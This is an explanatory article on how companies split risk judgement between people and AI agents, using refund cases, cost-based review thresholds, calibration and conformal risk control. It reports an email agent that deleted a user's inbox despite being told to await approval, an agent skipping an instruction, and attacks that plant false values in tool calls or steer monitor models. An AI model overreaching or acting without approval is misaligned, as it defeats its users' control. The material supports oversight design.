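# How people and AI agents divide the judgement of risk: thresholds, review triggers and tolerable uncertainty

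## What people decide and what the agent decides

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by choosing and using tools. It can search a database, send an email or issue a payment without a person directing each step. Some of those actions cause harm when the agent gets them wrong, so the people who deploy it must decide what it may do alone, what a person must review first and what it may never do. They seldom have time to judge every action themselves, so software does much of the judging. It sorts each proposed action by type and estimates how likely the action is to cause harm.

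Customer refunds are a useful example because the stakes are easy to measure in money. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for product teams, lists refund approval among the tasks that suit an agent, because the decision depends on context and exceptions that a fixed checklist handles badly.

### One refund, from request to decision

*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a transcript of a simple case. A customer who pays $899 a month for software wants a refund because a feature has stopped working. The agent verifies the account and accepts the complaint, but it is only allowed to pay refunds of up to $500 directly. It therefore escalates the request, which means passing the decision to a human reviewer, by opening a ticket for a billing administrator.

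Suppose the company in the same case also uses risk scores. The agent proposes the refund by writing a call to a payment tool, with the account and the amount. Before any money moves, software between the agent and the payment system holds the call while a model classifies the action and gives it a risk score, a number or grade for how likely or how serious harm is. The company has set a threshold of 10%, the score at which a refund goes to review instead of being paid automatically. If the model estimates a 4% chance that this refund is improper, the refund would go through on its score alone.

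But the company also requires a person to review any refund above $500. That rule is a review trigger, which is any condition that sends a case to a person, such as a score above a threshold, a category of action or a run of failures. The work then pauses. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that its developer toolkit records an interruption instead of executing the call and saves the state of the task. The same run resumes once someone has approved or rejected the refund.

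Hard limits should settle some decisions before they reach a reviewer. A company might, for example, forbid refunds to any account other than the one that paid, however harmless a particular case looks.

### Whose judgement goes where

In that story, people decided which outcomes are unacceptable, what triggers a review, who does the reviewing, and how much error the company will accept before it requires a review (its tolerable uncertainty). For each case, the agent decides what kind of action is involved, how likely harm is, how bad it would be, and whether the user authorised the action.

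Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, argues that a risk estimate should rest on facts and stay independent of what the decision maker prefers. Preferences enter when someone decides what to do about the risk, and they differ between people and organisations. An AI system that supports such decisions therefore needs a risk attitude that matches the decision maker's, and it has to be transparent enough for people to check.

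In practice, the division between what people decide and what the agent decides is less clear. OpenAI advises developers to rate each of an agent's tools as low, medium or high risk, based on whether it can change anything or only read, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved. Someone has to decide how much each factor matters before a model can apply the scale, so a rating of "high" reflects that person's preferences.

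Whether an action is authorised is separate from whether it is dangerous. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) distinguishes what a task requires from what a user is comfortable leaving to the agent. Someone who asks for a ride to the airport has authorised the payment, but may still want the agent to ask before paying. Overreach is an action beyond what the user asked for or authorised, such as reading someone's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. A refund agent that also cancelled the customer's subscription would overreach even if the cancellation did no damage.

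Judging risk can be hard for an agent even when the task is a routine refund. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language-model agents on shop-administration cases in which the visible signs often point to the wrong decision. For example, a refund request may look fraudulent until the agent opens the order history and finds evidence that clears the customer. The agents scored between 32% and 55%, with partial credit for cautious alternatives. The cases are deliberately misleading and newer models have since appeared, so the results don't measure how often agents get ordinary refunds wrong, but they do show that a risk score can be wrong because the agent never opened the right page.

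### Probability, severity and unknown odds

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024, *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*). The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them, which gives the expected loss. A 1% chance of losing $900 has an expected loss of $9, and so does a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $900,000, say through a fault that refunds a thousand customers at once. Few companies would treat the two alike. Paté-Cornell points out that, in general, an average is not enough for a risk-averse decision maker, who gives extra weight to the extremes. This is one reason to keep a hard limit alongside a score.

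Multiplying also assumes that the probability is known. People know the odds of a fair die, even though they can't predict the next throw. If the die may be loaded, they are unsure of the odds too. Paté-Cornell calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatory and the second epistemic. Zanotti and colleagues also describe severe uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no meaningful way to attach probabilities to them. They think general-purpose AI systems often create this situation because the systems are new and have so many possible uses.

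A refund desk can face both conditions in one week. For a product it has sold for years, the company has thousands of past refunds and can count how many were fraudulent. It has no such record for a new product, or for a new trick that works only on AI agents. Paté-Cornell holds that Bayesian probability, which expresses a degree of belief based on all available information, including expert opinion, can cover cases without statistics. Zanotti and colleagues doubt that every uncertainty can be turned into a meaningful number. For someone setting a threshold, this disagreement matters less than it seems. A model will produce a score for the new trick as readily as for the old product, but nobody can check that score against experience until outcomes come in. People can still require review for the whole unfamiliar category without estimating its odds.

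### Misses, false alarms and calibration

The table below follows 1,000 proposed refunds, with invented figures. The company reviews every refund that scores 10% or more.

| Risk score | Refunds | Harmful | Harmless | Treatment |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.5% | 800 | 4 | 796 | Automatic |
| 2% | 100 | 2 | 98 | Automatic |
| 10% | 70 | 7 | 63 | Review |
| 50% | 30 | 15 | 15 | Review |
| Total | 1,000 | 28 | 972 | |

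Six harmful refunds go through automatically, and these are misses, or false negatives. Of the 100 refunds that reviewers see, 78 are harmless, and these are false alarms, or false positives. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because a system that paid every refund without review would be right 97.2% of the time but stop no fraud.

Reviewers can also miss some of the harmful refunds sent to them. If they reject 11 of the 22 harmful refunds they see, their catch rate is 50%, and the 11 they approve bring the total number of misses to 17.

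Lowering the threshold to 2% would require 100 more reviews and would catch two more harmful refunds before payment, provided the reviewers recognised them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a missed harmful refund and a review each cost the company, which the scores don't measure.

The scores in the table are well calibrated, meaning that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. Of the 70 refunds scored at 10%, for example, 7 turned out harmful. If 21 had been harmful, the model would still have ranked the groups in the right order, but a threshold based on a 10% chance of harm would have been set in the wrong place. The company can detect this kind of error only if someone also checks a sample of the refunds that ran automatically, because harmful ones among them would otherwise go unnoticed.

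### Why a written instruction is not a limit

Engineers call language-model agents probabilistic because the model picks each piece of its output from several possibilities, some more likely than others. The same refund can therefore get a different label on a second run. Yan had a model classify 20 software tools, ten clear cases and ten difficult ones, ten times each. The action labels varied between runs for five of the difficult tools and none of the clear ones. Yan chose the tools to show this contrast, so the result doesn't measure how common the problem is.

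Wording can affect a model's judgement more than chance does. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 models the same judging tasks in two wordings, and repeated each wording unchanged to measure noise. Beyond that noise, rewording reduced agreement by about 18 percentage points when the models rated a summary from one to five. On three tasks with only two possible answers, it reduced agreement by 3 to 6 points. For two of those three, the effect did not meet the researchers' preset minimum size once they allowed for similarities between models from the same vendor. The tasks concerned the quality of text, so it is an inference, though a reasonable one, that a one-to-five risk rating would vary with wording in the same way.

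Work closer to agents has found smaller shifts in results. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests models as judges of agents' tool calls, reports that one model's overall result moved by at most 0.6 points across settings that control randomness, while small changes in wording could shift results by 1 to 5 points. An overall result can stay the same while individual verdicts change in both directions, so a customer whose refund is near the threshold could still get a different decision.

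An agent also relies on the same model to follow its written instructions. The agent that respected the $500 limit skipped an instruction to offer scripted alternatives before any refund, because it took the script's insistent wording for an attempt at manipulation. In February 2026, an email agent deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her approval (Fortune, 2026). The inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation to save space, and in Yue's words, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, "it lost my original instruction".

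An enforced limit is one that software outside the model applies. Anthropic states that ordinary software applies the permission rules in Claude Code, its programming agent, and that written instructions only shape what the model tries to do. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a similar service that checks each tool call outside the agent's code. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, the service's rules can use a risk score, require an earlier approval or keep a running total under a budget.

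Enforced rules apply exactly as people write them, including any mistakes. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a company that limits refunds to "$500 or less". The accompanying code permits only amounts below 500, so it would block a refund of exactly $500. A rule can also be too narrow. Anthropic warns that a rule against one common command for publishing code does not match the same command written slightly differently.

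### Four arrangements

The simplest arrangement is for a person to approve every action, including the $899 refund and every $12 one. Each decision stays with someone who can look at the actual case, but reviewing every request takes time and may lead to approval fatigue, where reviewers pay less attention as requests accumulate.

In Yan's version of standing rules, users set "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, and the rule governs every later action of that kind. AWS describes standing approvals as moving people's judgement from each action to the moment they grant the permission. People must then judge cases that have not happened yet. An "ask" rule avoids that difficulty because the user still decides on each action.

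A second model can take the reviewer's place, looking at the task and the proposed action and then either allowing the action or stopping it. Claude Code now starts interactive sessions this way by default, though Anthropic cautions that this "does not guarantee safety". When Claude Code itself sends an action to the second model, it leaves out the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so that hostile text in them cannot steer both models.

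When review happens only on a trigger, the agent works alone until a set condition brings in a person. OpenAI recommends two triggers, repeated failure at a task and high-risk actions such as "authorizing large refunds". This arrangement needs the least human attention and depends the most on choosing the right triggers. AWS warns that without clear criteria, some high-risk actions go ahead while low-risk ones wait in a queue.

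Real products mix the four. Claude Code applies the user's standing rules first, lets most read-only actions through and sends most of the rest to the second model. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the person. Anthropic set both limits and users cannot change them, so the vendor makes some of the human decisions.

### What kinds of evidence exist

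Product documentation shows how a vendor intends its controls to work, and OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all sell the systems they describe. Several other kinds of evidence bear on how well the controls work. Mathematical theory can be used to derive a threshold from stated costs, but not to check whether a company stated those costs correctly. Judgement studies examine how consistently people turn their views about risk into numbers and rules. Benchmarks measure how well a model classifies and scores a fixed set of test cases with known answers, but a company's own cases may be quite different.

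Controlled experiments can isolate how an arrangement affects people's choices, though usually in short sessions with pretend money. Hospitals, courts and child welfare agencies have used risk scores on real people for years, so their trials and records cover real consequences. Most of that evidence concerns older statistical tools rather than agents. Usage records and incident reports come from working agents, but the companies choose much of what they publish, and a single incident doesn't show how often such incidents happen. Laws and company frameworks establish who has the authority to set a limit, and the other sources are needed to show whether anyone keeps to it.

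## Theory: deriving a review threshold from the costs of error

The 10% threshold in the refund example was arbitrary. A company that can put a cost on each kind of mistake can calculate a threshold instead. For a given probability that an action is harmful, the company compares the average cost of each possible response.

### Two choices, one threshold

Start with software that can only allow an action or stop it. Call the probability of harm p, the cost of a miss C_FN and the cost of a false alarm C_FP. Allowing the action costs p × C_FN on average, since an allowed action costs something only if it turns out harmful. Stopping it costs (1 − p) × C_FP. The two are equal when

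p = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

and at any higher probability it is cheaper to stop the action. If a miss costs $5,000 and a false alarm $100, the threshold is 100/5,100, or about 2%. The company should then stop an action that is 95% likely to be harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule and makes the same point about credit cards: a bank can be right to refuse a large purchase that is probably legitimate. Software trained only to be accurate uses a threshold of 50% by default, which is correct only when the two mistakes cost the same.

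The threshold depends on the ratio of the costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. But the ratio can differ from case to case, and then no single threshold is right for all of them. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent purchase is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent more fraud, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent purchase loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase when the chance of fraud exceeds about 15%, and a $5,000 purchase when it exceeds about 2.3%.

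Elkan also warns against the easy mistake of measuring costs from different starting points, and finds it in the cost table published with a set of German loan data. Suppose a bad loan loses 5 units and a good one earns 1. If the bank records that 1 both as a gain from lending and as a cost of refusing, it counts the money twice, and the probability of a bad loan above which it refuses to lend rises from 17% to 29%.

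### Adding the option to ask

Most companies have a third choice, which is to have someone else review the case. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that may decline to answer. In the cost version of the rule, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* restates, the system should abstain whenever the expected cost of its best guess exceeds the cost of abstaining. If a wrong answer costs $100 and an abstention costs $10, the system should abstain when its best guess has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. For a choice between "harmful" and "harmless", it should therefore abstain when the probability of harm is between 10% and 90%. If abstaining cost more than $50, the system should never abstain, because the better of two guesses is wrong at most half the time.

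*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies this reasoning to language-model agents. An agent should escalate when its chance of being right falls below 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs four times as much as a review, the agent needs to be at least 75% sure before it acts alone.

That rule gives every error the same cost. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) gives missed warm days and false alarms different costs in a system that predicts which days the Columbia River is too warm for salmon. In its illustrative scenario, a missed warm day costs as much as 100 expert reviews and a false alarm as much as three. If the experts are always right, the system should send them a day it labels safe when the label has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a day it labels too warm only when that chance exceeds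 33%.

Doctors face a similar choice when they can treat a patient, withhold treatment or run a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derived two thresholds for the probability that the patient has the disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test only if it is between the two.

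A test is worth running only if its result could change the decision. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, a review of this method by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), explains how the thresholds follow from this. Below the lower threshold, the disease would be too unlikely to justify treatment even after a positive result, and above the upper one, it would be too likely to leave untreated even after a negative result. The more accurate the test, the further apart the thresholds lie. These formulas assume the test has no cost or risk, and de Rooij and colleagues note that a costly or risky test may not be worthwhile for someone only just above the lower threshold.

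Human review of an agent's action works like such a test, since it costs money and reviewers sometimes miss the problem.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent handles refunds of $5,000 for a software company. If it pays an improper one, the company loses the full amount, so the harm H is $5,000. A review costs r = $5 of staff time. Refusing a proper refund costs V = $100 in complaints and lost goodwill. The reviewers' catch rate d is again 0.5. For simplicity, assume that reviewers never turn down a proper refund and that refusing an improper one costs nothing.

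The average cost of each treatment is then:

- Allow: pH
- Review: r + p(1 − d)H
- Refuse: (1 − p)V

The second line has two parts because the company pays for every review and still loses $5,000 whenever a reviewer approves an improper refund.

| Probability of harm | Allow | Review | Refuse | Cheapest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.1% | $5.00 | $7.50 | $99.90 | Allow |
| 1% | $50.00 | $30.00 | $99.00 | Review |
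| 3% | $150.00 | $80.00 | $97.00 | Review |
| 5% | $250.00 | $130.00 | $95.00 | Refuse |
| 10% | $500.00 | $255.00 | $90.00 | Refuse |

Review begins where the first two costs are equal: pH = r + p(1 − d)H. Subtracting p(1 − d)H from both sides gives pdH = r, so the threshold is p = r/(dH) = 5/2,500, or 0.2%. Above this threshold, the loss that review is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of the reviewer's time.

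The threshold for refusing a refund is the value of p at which r + p(1 − d)H = (1 − p)V. Solving for p gives (V − r)/((1 − d)H + V), which is 95/2,600, or about 3.7%. Above that threshold, the review and the improper refunds that reviewers would miss together cost more than turning away honest customers.

These thresholds would change how the company handles all 1,000 refunds in the earlier table. With the costs above, it should review the 900 that it paid automatically and refuse the 100 that it reviewed. Its total cost would fall from $85,500 to $27,300. It would also need nine times as many reviews, and the calculation assumes that reviewers would still catch half of the improper refunds, though they may catch fewer if the extra work tires them.

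### What moves the zones

| Harm H | Catch rate d | Review begins at | Refusal begins at |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $500 | 0.5 | 2% | 27% |
| $5,000 | 0.5 | 0.2% | 3.7% |
| $50,000 | 0.5 | 0.02% | 0.38% |
| $5,000 | 0.1 | 1% | 2.1% |
| $5,000 | 0.9 | 0.11% | 16% |

When the harm is ten times as large, both thresholds fall to roughly a tenth of their previous values. Reviewers who catch more improper refunds widen the middle zone in both directions, because it is worth consulting them about smaller risks and relying on them for larger ones. The zone shrinks as the catch rate falls. If reviewers caught fewer than about 5% of improper refunds, the zone would disappear, and the company would do better to skip review and use the two-way threshold of 2%.

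Reviewers can also refuse proper refunds. If they wrongly refused 5% of them, each review of a proper refund would cost another $5 on average, and the review threshold would double to 0.4%. Yu and colleagues show that sending a group of cases to a reviewer raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on those cases. In their river data, the break-even point was between 90% and 95%, so an expert who was right 90% of the time would have lowered accuracy.

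*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) models a junior agent that can hand over a long task to a more reliable senior one partway through. As in the refund example, the junior should escalate more readily when the senior is reliable, errors are costly and escalation is cheap. It should also escalate more readily early in the task, when handing over avoids paying for more of its own steps.

### Where the derivation fails

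The threshold works only if the probabilities are accurate, which is hard to ensure when the threshold is low. Among 1,000 refunds with a 0.2% chance of harm, about two will be harmful, so a company needs many thousands of outcomes to check scores in that range. Even small errors in these scores matter. If a refund's true risk is 0.6% and the model scores it at 0.1%, the software allows it at an average cost of $30, when a review would have reduced the cost to $20.

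Elkan writes that naive Bayes, a common type of classifier, tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. The remedy is to set the threshold by trying different values on cases with known outcomes. Yu and colleagues found that better ranking did not guarantee lower costs. They trained a separate model to estimate when the river predictions were wrong, and it ranked errors slightly better than the predictor's own confidence did (0.889 against 0.869 on a scale where 1 is perfect). But using it cost 0.567 review units a day, compared with 0.416 for Chow's rule with the predictor's own confidence. The trained model had to estimate risks near the 1% threshold from only 1,195 examples, and it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for Chow's rule.

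Scores are least trustworthy on cases unlike any the model has seen. Yu and colleagues tried a fallback that raises the estimated risk to at least 50% whenever the inputs lie far from the training data. With perfect reviewers, this forces a review whenever an error costs more than twice as much as a review. When they moved the system to ten other river stations, the fallback flagged every case. Reviewing every case had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, but only if reviewers were assumed to be perfect and unlimited in number.

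People disagree about how to value some harms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which concerns the most capable general-purpose models, points out that setting a threshold for such harms means deciding how much to value a human life or future generations, and how cautious to be when uncertainty is high. It also warns that tying big decisions to a risk estimate gives people a reason to produce low estimates.

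Any threshold implies a price for the harm, even if nobody has named one. Rearranging r/(dH) shows that if a company's reviews cost $5 and catch half of errors, and it reviews only when the risk is above 1%, it is acting as if the harm were worth $1,000. If the harm is the leak of a patient's medical file, someone should at least see that figure. Getting a sensible figure from people is also difficult. De Rooij and colleagues report that doctors' intuitive thresholds for treating tuberculosis were 20% to 50%, while thresholds calculated from harms and benefits were 2% to 3%.

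Averages are also a poor guide when a loss can't be undone. A large company can treat an occasional $5,000 loss as a running cost, but a company that a single loss would bankrupt won't survive to average it over later cases. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) explains why money is an unreliable measure here. Someone who thinks a claim is four times as likely to be true as false should accept an even bet on it for $1, yet a person of moderate means might sensibly refuse the same bet for $1,000. A gambler can often choose a smaller stake, but a skater testing thin ice can't choose to fall only partway in. An agent that deletes a database is in the skater's position. H is the cost of restoring the backup if one exists, and otherwise the value of the data.

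The last problem is whose costs to include in the formula. The $100 cost of refusing a proper refund covers only the company's loss. The customer is also out $5,000 for as long as the refusal stands. If the company included that loss, V would be $5,100 and refusal would begin at about 67% instead of 3.7%. In the earlier table, the 70 refunds that scored 10% would then go to a reviewer, and 63 honest customers would get their money. The formula gives no basis for choosing between the two figures. A company that sets its own threshold has little reason to choose the higher threshold unless a regulator, a contract or the fear of losing customers forces it to.

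### Hard limits and very high prices

One response to these problems is to give terrible outcomes an enormous price. Suppose the company prices one such outcome at $50 million and keeps its other figures the same. Review then begins at a probability of 1 in 5 million, and refusal at about 1 in 263,000. This falls short of a ban, because an action scored at 1 in 10 million would still go ahead without review, and no one can verify a score that small.

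A large benefit can also outweigh a high price. If the agent estimated that refusing the action would cost $10 million, it would refuse only if the chance of loss were above about 29%. It would send an action with a 20% chance of a $50 million loss to reviewers who miss half of what they should stop. A high price can therefore fail to stop a dangerous action if an attacker influences the agent's estimate of the benefit or the chance of loss, or if the agent misreads the situation. A hard limit avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on either estimate.

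If an outcome is assigned an infinite loss, allowing any action with even a tiny chance of causing it has an infinite expected loss. So does sending the action for review, since reviewers can miss things. Almost everything an agent does has some remote chance of contributing to disaster, so the agent would have to refuse nearly all its work. A useful hard limit therefore applies to something software can check directly, such as the tool, the account or the amount, rather than to the probability of an outcome. For example, software can directly enforce "never pay a refund to a different account", but not "never assist fraud".

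Designs for agents often combine limits and scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule under which an agent escalates if its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible, or the action exceeds a spending limit. Any one condition is enough, so the agent escalates an irreversible action even when it is likely to succeed. These conditions are review triggers, since a person may still approve the action. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a stricter order in which software first applies rules that deny an action unconditionally, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and sends whatever remains to a person. It sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, and notes that overly coarse categories block safe actions while very fine ones are hard to maintain. If a language model does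 the sorting, though, a limit can fail when the model puts an action in the wrong category.

A hard limit that forbids paying refunds to a different account also blocks legitimate requests, such as one from a customer whose bank account has closed since the purchase. With the costs in the worked example, refusing every request to redirect a refund is the cheapest option only if more than 3.7% of them are improper. The company may still prefer the hard limit if it has no reliable estimate of that share, or if it expects fraudsters to learn how to obtain low scores.

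The statistician Abraham Wald proposed minimax, a rule for choosing without probabilities by picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the refund example, the worst outcome costs $5,000 if the company allows the refund, $2,505 if it sends the refund to reviewers who catch half, and $100 if it refuses. Under minimax, the company would therefore refuse every refund, including those almost certain to be proper. Jeffrey calls minimax an unprofitable extreme of caution as a general rule, but accepts that maximum caution is sometimes right. He writes that an account of when it is right is missing. People who write hard limits decide whether it is right for one category of action at a time.

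### Can scoring be separated from valuing?

These calculations divide the work between the model, which supplies p, and people, who supply H, r and V. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s over whether such a division is possible. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that for scientists it is not. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner compares the claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Anyone would demand more evidence for the drug claim, for ethical reasons.

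The threshold formulas express the same idea in numbers. With the figures above, software should pay a $500 refund without review only if the estimated probability that it is proper is at least 98%, and a $5,000 refund only if it is at least 99.8%. A model that labels each refund only "safe" or "unsafe" has already applied some such threshold, which implies a weighting of the costs of error that may not match the company's.

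Jeffrey's answer was that scientists should report probabilities and let others decide, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The same probability could be high enough for a vet vaccinating pet monkeys but too low for a doctor vaccinating children, so no single verdict on the vaccine serves both. Applying the strictest standard to everyone would be wrong for the vet.

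This is a good argument for having models output scores instead of verdicts. One vendor's model may serve thousands of companies. If it scores an action at 1% and the companies' other costs match the worked example, a company facing a $500 loss should allow the action, one facing $5,000 should review it and one facing $50,000 should refuse it.

The theory is also an argument against asking the agent itself when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as loan approvals and told them how accurate a simple prediction rule was in such cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time. Neither GPT-5-mini nor GPT-5-nano, which come from the same company, was told what errors cost. GPT-5-mini's threshold was 53%, which would be right if an error cost about twice as much as a review. GPT-5-nano's was 91%, which would be right if an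 error cost about 11 times as much as a review.

Stating the costs helped some models more than others. When the researchers added a sentence saying that an error cost four times as much as an escalation, GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 65% to 76%, and more reasoning effort raised it to 87%. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the same sentence alone raised the share only from 62% to 64%. Stronger models are now available, but ordinary software can compare a score with a threshold without error, so there is little reason to leave that step to any model.

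Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's kind of answer. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is p accepts the hypothesis that the probability is p, and so still makes a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any others, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the strongest against his view.

How much this matters for an agent depends on how it estimates the risk. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a customer's account is secure, which would make the risk of a refund 0.1%, and a 20% chance that someone has hijacked it, which would make the risk 4%. The average is 0.88%, so the refund should go to review. A model that averages in this way doesn't have to accept either possibility as true. But if it assumes the more likely case and reports 0.1%, the refund goes through, and the model has done what Rudner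 describes by treating "the account is secure" as established.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that value judgements enter well before anyone has a probability to report, when scientists choose a method, describe their data and interpret the results. People who receive only the final figure cannot see these choices, so they cannot correct for them.

Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and got different tumour counts each time. In 1990 the seven experts disagreed so often that they settled cases by majority vote. Deciding whether to count borderline growths as cancer meant choosing between the risk of needless regulation and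 the risk to public health. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would not have solved this, because the higher doses visibly damaged the liver in other ways. Maine relaxed its rules after the 1990 count.

An agent makes many choices of this kind before it produces a score. It decides whether a mismatched address is a warning sign or a typing error, and whether a payment to an unhappy customer is a refund or a goodwill credit, which may fall under a different rule that requires no review. It also decides when to stop looking, which is where the web agents that Sakib and colleagues tested often went wrong. Stopping early saves a little time but risks a miss, so the agent is trading one cost against another even though its instructions don't specify any costs.

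Jeffrey's separation therefore works for the last step, from score to treatment, but not for the steps that produce the score. Calibration checks don't fully solve this problem, because someone must first decide which past cases count as harmful, and borderline refunds are as open to dispute as borderline tumours. A company can make some of these choices itself by listing the records an agent must open before it scores a refund and by requiring the stricter category whenever two seem to fit. It can also give reviewers the evidence along with the score, so that they can notice when the agent has miscategorised a case.

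## Theory: limits on error rates, accumulated risk and reviewer capacity

A hospital that can't put a price on a leaked patient file may still be able to say how often it would tolerate a leak. It can then look for a threshold that meets this tolerable error rate, without calculating the cost of a leak.

### Fixing one error rate

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the classic form of this approach in 1933. Someone sets a ceiling on the more serious kind of error, then chooses the rule that makes the other kind as rare as possible. For the refund company, this means capping the share of harmful refunds that go through and reviewing as few harmless ones as the cap allows. With the 1,000 invented refunds from earlier, and reviewers who catch everything they see, the company has four options:

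| Review refunds that score at least | Harmful refunds missed | Harmless refunds reviewed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 13 of 28 (46%) | 15 of 972 (1.5%) |
| 10% | 6 of 28 (21%) | 78 of 972 (8%) |
| 2% | 4 of 28 (14%) | 176 of 972 (18%) |
| 0.5% | 0 of 28 (0%) | 972 of 972 (100%) |

A 15% limit on misses leads to a threshold of 2%. A 10% limit would mean reviewing everything, because the scores are too coarse for a threshold in between.

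Like any threshold, this one implies a judgement about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. A company that chooses 2% over 10% accepts 98 more false alarms to prevent two misses, so it treats a miss as at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

A ceiling on the error rate must also specify the denominator. At the 10% threshold, the six misses are 21% of harmful refunds, 0.6% of all refunds and 0.67% of the refunds paid automatically. A vendor that promises an error rate below 1% would meet that limit as a share of all refunds or of automatic payments, but far exceed it as a share of harmful refunds.

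### Choosing the threshold from past cases

A threshold that keeps errors to 1% in one batch of cases may let through more in the next, especially if the company picked it because it did well on the first batch. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule that corrects for this. The company takes n past cases with known outcomes and chooses the least cautious threshold for which

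(n/(n+1)) × R + B/(n+1) ≤ α

Here R is the average loss on the past cases at that threshold, B is the largest loss a single case can cause and α is the limit. If a miss, meaning a harmful refund that goes through, counts as 1 and everything else as 0, then B is 1 and R is the share of cases that are misses. With 1,000 cases and a limit of 1%, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/1,001 ≤ 0.01, which allows at most nine misses. With 100 cases it allows none. With 50, even zero misses gives 1/51, or about 2%, so no threshold qualifies and the company has to use its most cautious setting.

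The extra term gives the next case the largest possible loss. If the average loss over all n + 1 cases is still at most α, and the next case is equally likely to be any of them, its expected loss is at most α.

The rule works even when the scores are poor. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, applied it to agents' tool calls while attackers tried to plant false values in them. One detector was much better than the other at telling planted values from genuine ones (0.93 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing). Under a 2% limit, the rate of harmful values in the fields for recipients and accounts was 0.3% or less with either detector. With a worse detector, the software has to stop more harmless actions to stay within the same limit.

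The guarantee holds on average across possible calibrations. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a 10% limit on the share of each polyp missed. Across 1,000 random splits of the images, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so a company that calibrates only once could easily end up with a miss rate of 11%.

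The rule also assumes exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the next one were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new product, an updated model or a fraudster who has learned which requests go through breaks this assumption. Rahman and colleagues bound how much the limit can weaken. For example, if 5% of new cases are of a kind that never appeared among the old ones, a 1% limit rises to 6%.

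In their experiments, a simpler threshold was fixed on attacks that left the false value word for word in the text the agent read. When attackers stopped doing this, the threshold let through 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibrating their own method on the new attacks cut the rate to 0.04%, but the detector was now close to useless, so the software had to block or change 84% of harmless values.

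*CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies the rule to an agent that taps and types on a phone. The user chooses a limit on harm, one model scores each proposed action, and actions below the calibrated threshold go ahead. For the rest, another model recommends asking the user, reconsidering or giving up. On 150 tasks designed to go wrong, CORA handled 80% correctly, compared with 44% for AutoGLM, an unprotected phone agent. But CORA's rate of harmful steps was slightly higher, at 4.4% against 3.6%, so the improvement came from intervening at the right times. The tasks came from a different source than the calibration data, so the guarantee did not strictly apply to them.

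Feng and colleagues explain that a limit of 1% means no more than 1% of the agent's autonomous actions are harmful. But their formula measures harmful actions as a share of all the actions the agent proposes. If the agent carries out only half of its proposals autonomously, up to 2% of those autonomous actions could be harmful.

### What an average hides

Suppose changes to customers' bank details make up 1% of an agent's actions. A 1% limit on harm across all actions would then allow all of those changes to be fraudulent, if no other action caused harm. In general, the harm rate within a category can be as high as the overall limit divided by the category's share of actions.

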